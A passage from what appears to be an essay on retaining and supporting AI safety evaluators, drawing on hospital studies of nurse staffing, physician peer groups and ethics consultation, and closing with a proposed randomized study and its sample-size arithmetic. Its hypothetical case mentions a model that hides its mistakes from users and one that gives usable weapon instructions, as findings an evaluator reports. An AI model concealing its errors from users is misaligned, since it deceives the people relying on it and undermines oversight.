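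The study had no separate control group, and the hospitals rated their own progress. A well-run hospital might both meet more targets and keep its nurses happier for other reasons. The 77 targets also came as a package, so the study can't show which mattered.

### Staff, computing power and clear roles

More staff should reduce the number of tests that people have to cut short. *The Impact of a Planned Change to Nurse Staffing Levels* (Mc Carthy, Brady and colleagues, 2025) studied three Irish emergency departments that added the equivalent of 27.9 full-time nurses. Average emotional exhaustion fell from 30.7 to 25.6 on a scale of 0 to 54, and the share of nurses satisfied with their job rose from 52 to 78 percent. The share who intended to stay rose from 48 to 53 percent, but this change was not statistically significant.

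That last result leaves open whether adding staff helps people stay. By a rough calculation, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of 8 percentage points to a rise of 17. Some of the new posts had been filled for only two or three months, and the second survey took place in the first weeks of the pandemic. There was no comparison group, so the improvements are uncertain too.

AI companies may learn as much from how the departments set their staffing as from the results. The departments multiplied the number of patients in each urgency category by the hours of care each patient needs, from 0.58 for the least urgent to 6.13 for the most. An AI company could estimate the staff and computing hours needed to test each kind of model, then multiply by the number of planned releases of that kind. If the company doubled its releases, its safety budget would double unless someone openly decided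 otherwise. A company that pledges a fixed share of its computing power, as OpenAI did to its Superalignment team, also needs to publish how much the team received.

Aiken and colleagues found that nurses were also less likely to want to leave hospitals where the share of nurses who thought staffing was adequate had grown. Hospitals that met more targets were not noticeably more likely to improve on staffing (a correlation of 0.08), so a company probably can't rely on meeting targets to improve staffing.

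Clarifying roles is cheaper than hiring more staff. Ethics consultants described confusion over whether they were advising or deciding, and many responsible-AI staff had no official role. The Irish departments that added nurses also had the senior nurse on each shift supervise without caring for patients, though the study can't separate the effects of the two changes. An AI company could write a one-page document listing who may approve a release, whose advice they have to read first and who can delay it. Staff would still be overruled, but they would know in advance who could overrule them.

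### Colleagues and time off

Hospitals that pair their ethics consultants or limit their weeks on call report that this helps, and a safety team could do the same fairly easily. A second evaluator can check the reasoning behind an objection, and two people are harder to dismiss as difficult. The approach suits a team of 20 better than a team of three, where the person who needs a rest may be the only one who understands a particular test.

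*Colleagues Meeting to Promote and Sustain Satisfaction (COMPASS) Groups for Physician Well-Being* (West, Dyrbye and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomized trial of peer groups with 125 physicians at the Mayo Clinic. The groups met every two weeks for six months, without a trained leader, over a meal the clinic paid for, and discussed topics the researchers provided. Six months after the meetings ended, the share of physicians with burnout had fallen from 50 to 37 percent in the peer groups and risen from 41 to 43 percent in the control group.

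The effect on leaving is less clear than the paper suggests. At the end of the trial, 13 of 51 participants in the intervention group thought they were at least moderately likely to leave within two years, compared with 16 of 55 in the control group. The gap is about 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17 points. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001 for the difference in how the two groups changed, which is hard to reconcile with such small numbers. The trial also didn't measure moral distress.

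The physicians all worked for one employer and could discuss their work. Safety staff from different AI companies would have to avoid discussing unreleased models and security problems, but they could still talk about how long evaluators get for a test, whether anyone answers their reports and how they cope when nobody does. Relias Media describes a small precedent in hospitals, the Moral Distress Consultation Collaborative, a group of ten ethicists at six organizations. The group develops research and training and is not mainly meant to support its members, but it shows that ethicists can cooperate across employers.

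### Consultation services and resilience training

Moral distress consultations slightly lowered distress scores in hospitals, and they could help safety staff at AI companies find out what is blocking them. The two services that Amos and colleagues studied had a total of 14 active consultants, and most of those interviewed also cared for patients. New consultants could attend a four-day course before watching experienced ones. An AI company would also need consultants who don't report to the executives whose decisions staff object to.

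At a workshop described in *Bioethics and Burnout* (DeMichelis, Zlotnik Shaul and Kirsch, 2024), Canadian ethicists and health workers warned that going back over painful events in such conversations can itself be traumatic, especially when nobody can change the cause. Several recommended running the sessions with a mental health professional. They also advised hospitals to avoid programs that treat burnout as a personal deficiency.

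This warning applies most to resilience training. The training may help people sleep better and argue more calmly, which is useful to someone who wants to stay. Its effect on moral distress is unclear, and it doesn't give staff more time to run tests. It makes sense as an optional extra at a company that is also changing how it makes decisions.

### An evaluator overruled three times

In February, a hypothetical safety evaluator asks for four weeks to test whether a new model could help with cyberattacks, and gets ten days. In June, the evaluator reports that another model hides its mistakes from users, and recommends delaying its release. The head of the product releases it without replying. In October, the evaluator advises against letting an AI agent read customers' email by default. The executives study the report, explain why they think their monitoring is good enough, and go ahead.

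| Measure | February: too little time | June: no reply | October: reasoned disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review or delay | Could provide the missing days | Holds the release until someone reads the report | Provides a second opinion, which may favor the executives |
| Written answer | Makes a manager justify the short test | Tells the evaluator why, and may change the decision | Changes nothing |
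| Committed resources | Lets a bigger team finish in time | Changes nothing | Might pay for a test of the monitoring |
| Clear roles | Shows who can extend the test | Shows whether the head of product could decide alone | Shows in advance that executives decide |
| Paired reviewers, time off | Splits the work | Gives the evaluator an ally and a rest | Checks the evaluator's reasoning |
| Peer contact | Shows how long other companies allow | Offers sympathy, but no discussion of the model | Shows how others handle similar products |
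| Consultation service | Little, in ten days | May reveal why reports go unread | Helps the evaluator accept or pursue the disagreement |
| Resilience training | Less strain, same test | Less strain, same release | Less strain, same product |

The company should want to prevent what happened in February and June. October is different, because the executives did what decision-makers are supposed to do and may have been right. A company could guarantee that its evaluators never lost an argument only by giving them a veto.

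If the crescendo model is right, the evaluator will reach October with moral residue from the earlier episodes and may mistake a good-faith disagreement for another brush-off. A proper reply in June could therefore make the October decision easier to bear, even if the decision itself is the same.

### When lower distress is a bad sign

Distress can signal that something is wrong, so a company that reduces it may lose a warning. Kusterbeck describes a case from Hilary Mabel, an ethicist at Emory University. A physician refused to perform a tracheostomy, an operation to open the windpipe, because the patient would have a poor quality of life. Mabel acknowledged the physician's moral distress and discussed the option of stepping back from the case. The physician then decided to operate, and Mabel doubts the physician would have done so without the conversation.

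That may have been a good outcome, since the patient's family and the primary care team both thought the operation was appropriate. But suppose a safety evaluator refuses to approve a model because it gave usable instructions for making a weapon. If a sympathetic conversation leads the evaluator to sign, the evaluator is less distressed, but the model can still help someone make a weapon. A consultant at an AI company should therefore never be responsible for obtaining an approval.

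People can also stop feeling distressed because they have given up. One health worker quoted in *Mapping the conceptualisation, contributing factors and interventions of moral distress*, a review of African research, said, "You survive, then you become desensitised." *Quitting before leaving* (Burris, Detert and Chiaburu, 2008) links speaking up to how attached people feel to their employer. The danger, as its title suggests, is that someone may stop objecting long before they resign.

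None of this is a reason to keep staff distressed. Distress is an unreliable warning because managers can't see it and the people who feel it most may leave. A dated objection with a written answer keeps the warning on record even if the person who raised it later feels better or quits. To tell whether staff feel better or have given up, a company needs to look at distress and objections together. If distress falls while staff keep objecting and some of their objections change decisions, conditions have probably improved. If distress and objections both fall while outside testers find as many problems as before, staff have probably stopped trying.

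### Designing a study

A study could test whether any of these measures work. Written answers would be a good measure to test because they take few resources and a company can introduce them in some teams before others. The company should choose at random which teams start first. Deng and colleagues have called for more long-term research on responsible-AI staff, and research on safety staff is needed at least as much.

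The survey could begin with the single question of the Moral Distress Thermometer and add items adapted from the MMD-HP. Three of its items need no changes. These are possible replacements for some of the others:

| Hospital situation (shortened) | Version for safety staff |
|---|---|
| Caring for more patients than is safe | Having more models to evaluate than I can test properly |
| No administrative action on a problem that is compromising care | No action from leaders on a safety problem I reported |
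| Documentation that gets in the way of care | Filling in safety documents instead of testing |
| Pressure not to act on a colleague's unreported error | Pressure to leave a bad test result out of a report |
| Poor communication within the team | Learning about a release after the decision to make it |

Researchers would first have to test these questions on safety staff to check that people understand them and that nothing important is missing. The questions should cover the past three months, and researchers should report how often each situation occurred separately from how distressing it was. Lang-Illievich and colleagues suggest that scales of individual distress may lead researchers to favor remedies aimed at individuals. The study should therefore also count the objections staff raise, the replies they get and the decisions that change, and outside raters should judge how serious each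 objection was.

Protecting anonymity is difficult in a small team. If five people average 4 on the Thermometer in March, their scores total 20. If one of them leaves and the other four, whose feelings haven't changed, average 3 in June, the new total is 12, so anyone who sees both averages can work out that the person who left had scored 8. A university should hold the answers and publish results only for groups of at least ten, and never for a group before and after a single departure. Aiken and colleagues took a similar precaution by combining Sweden and Norway in their charts, because few hospitals there had taken part.

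The company would send the university a list of departures, which the researchers would match to the survey with a code the company never sees. The researchers should also record who moved to a product team, separate dismissals from resignations, and ask where people went.

The hardest requirement is the number of people. Suppose that 20 percent of safety staff normally leave each year and that written answers would cut this to 10 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level, each group needs:

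[1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9)]² ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 199 people

Here 1.96 comes from the significance level, 0.84 from the power, and 0.15 is the average of the two rates. The two groups together need 398 people, slightly more than the 373 or so safety staff in Parmy Olson's count of four companies, so no single company could run this study alone. A company with 50 safety staff would expect five departures in one group and two or three in the other, a difference that could easily happen by chance.

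Assigning whole teams raises the number of people needed, because people on the same team tend to leave for the same reasons. With teams of ten and a modest correlation of 0.05 within teams, each group would need about 289 people. Following everyone for two years would more than offset this increase. At the same yearly rates, 36 percent of one group and 19 percent of the other would have left by then, so each group would need only about 157 people, or 314 in all. The four companies could manage that if nearly all their safety staff took part and half of the teams waited two years for written answers.

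Halving attrition would be a remarkable success for a measure as simple as written answers. Detecting a reduction of a quarter would take far more safety staff than these companies employ. Changed decisions should be more common than resignations, so a pooled study would have a better chance of detecting an improvement in safety staff's effectiveness than in their retention.
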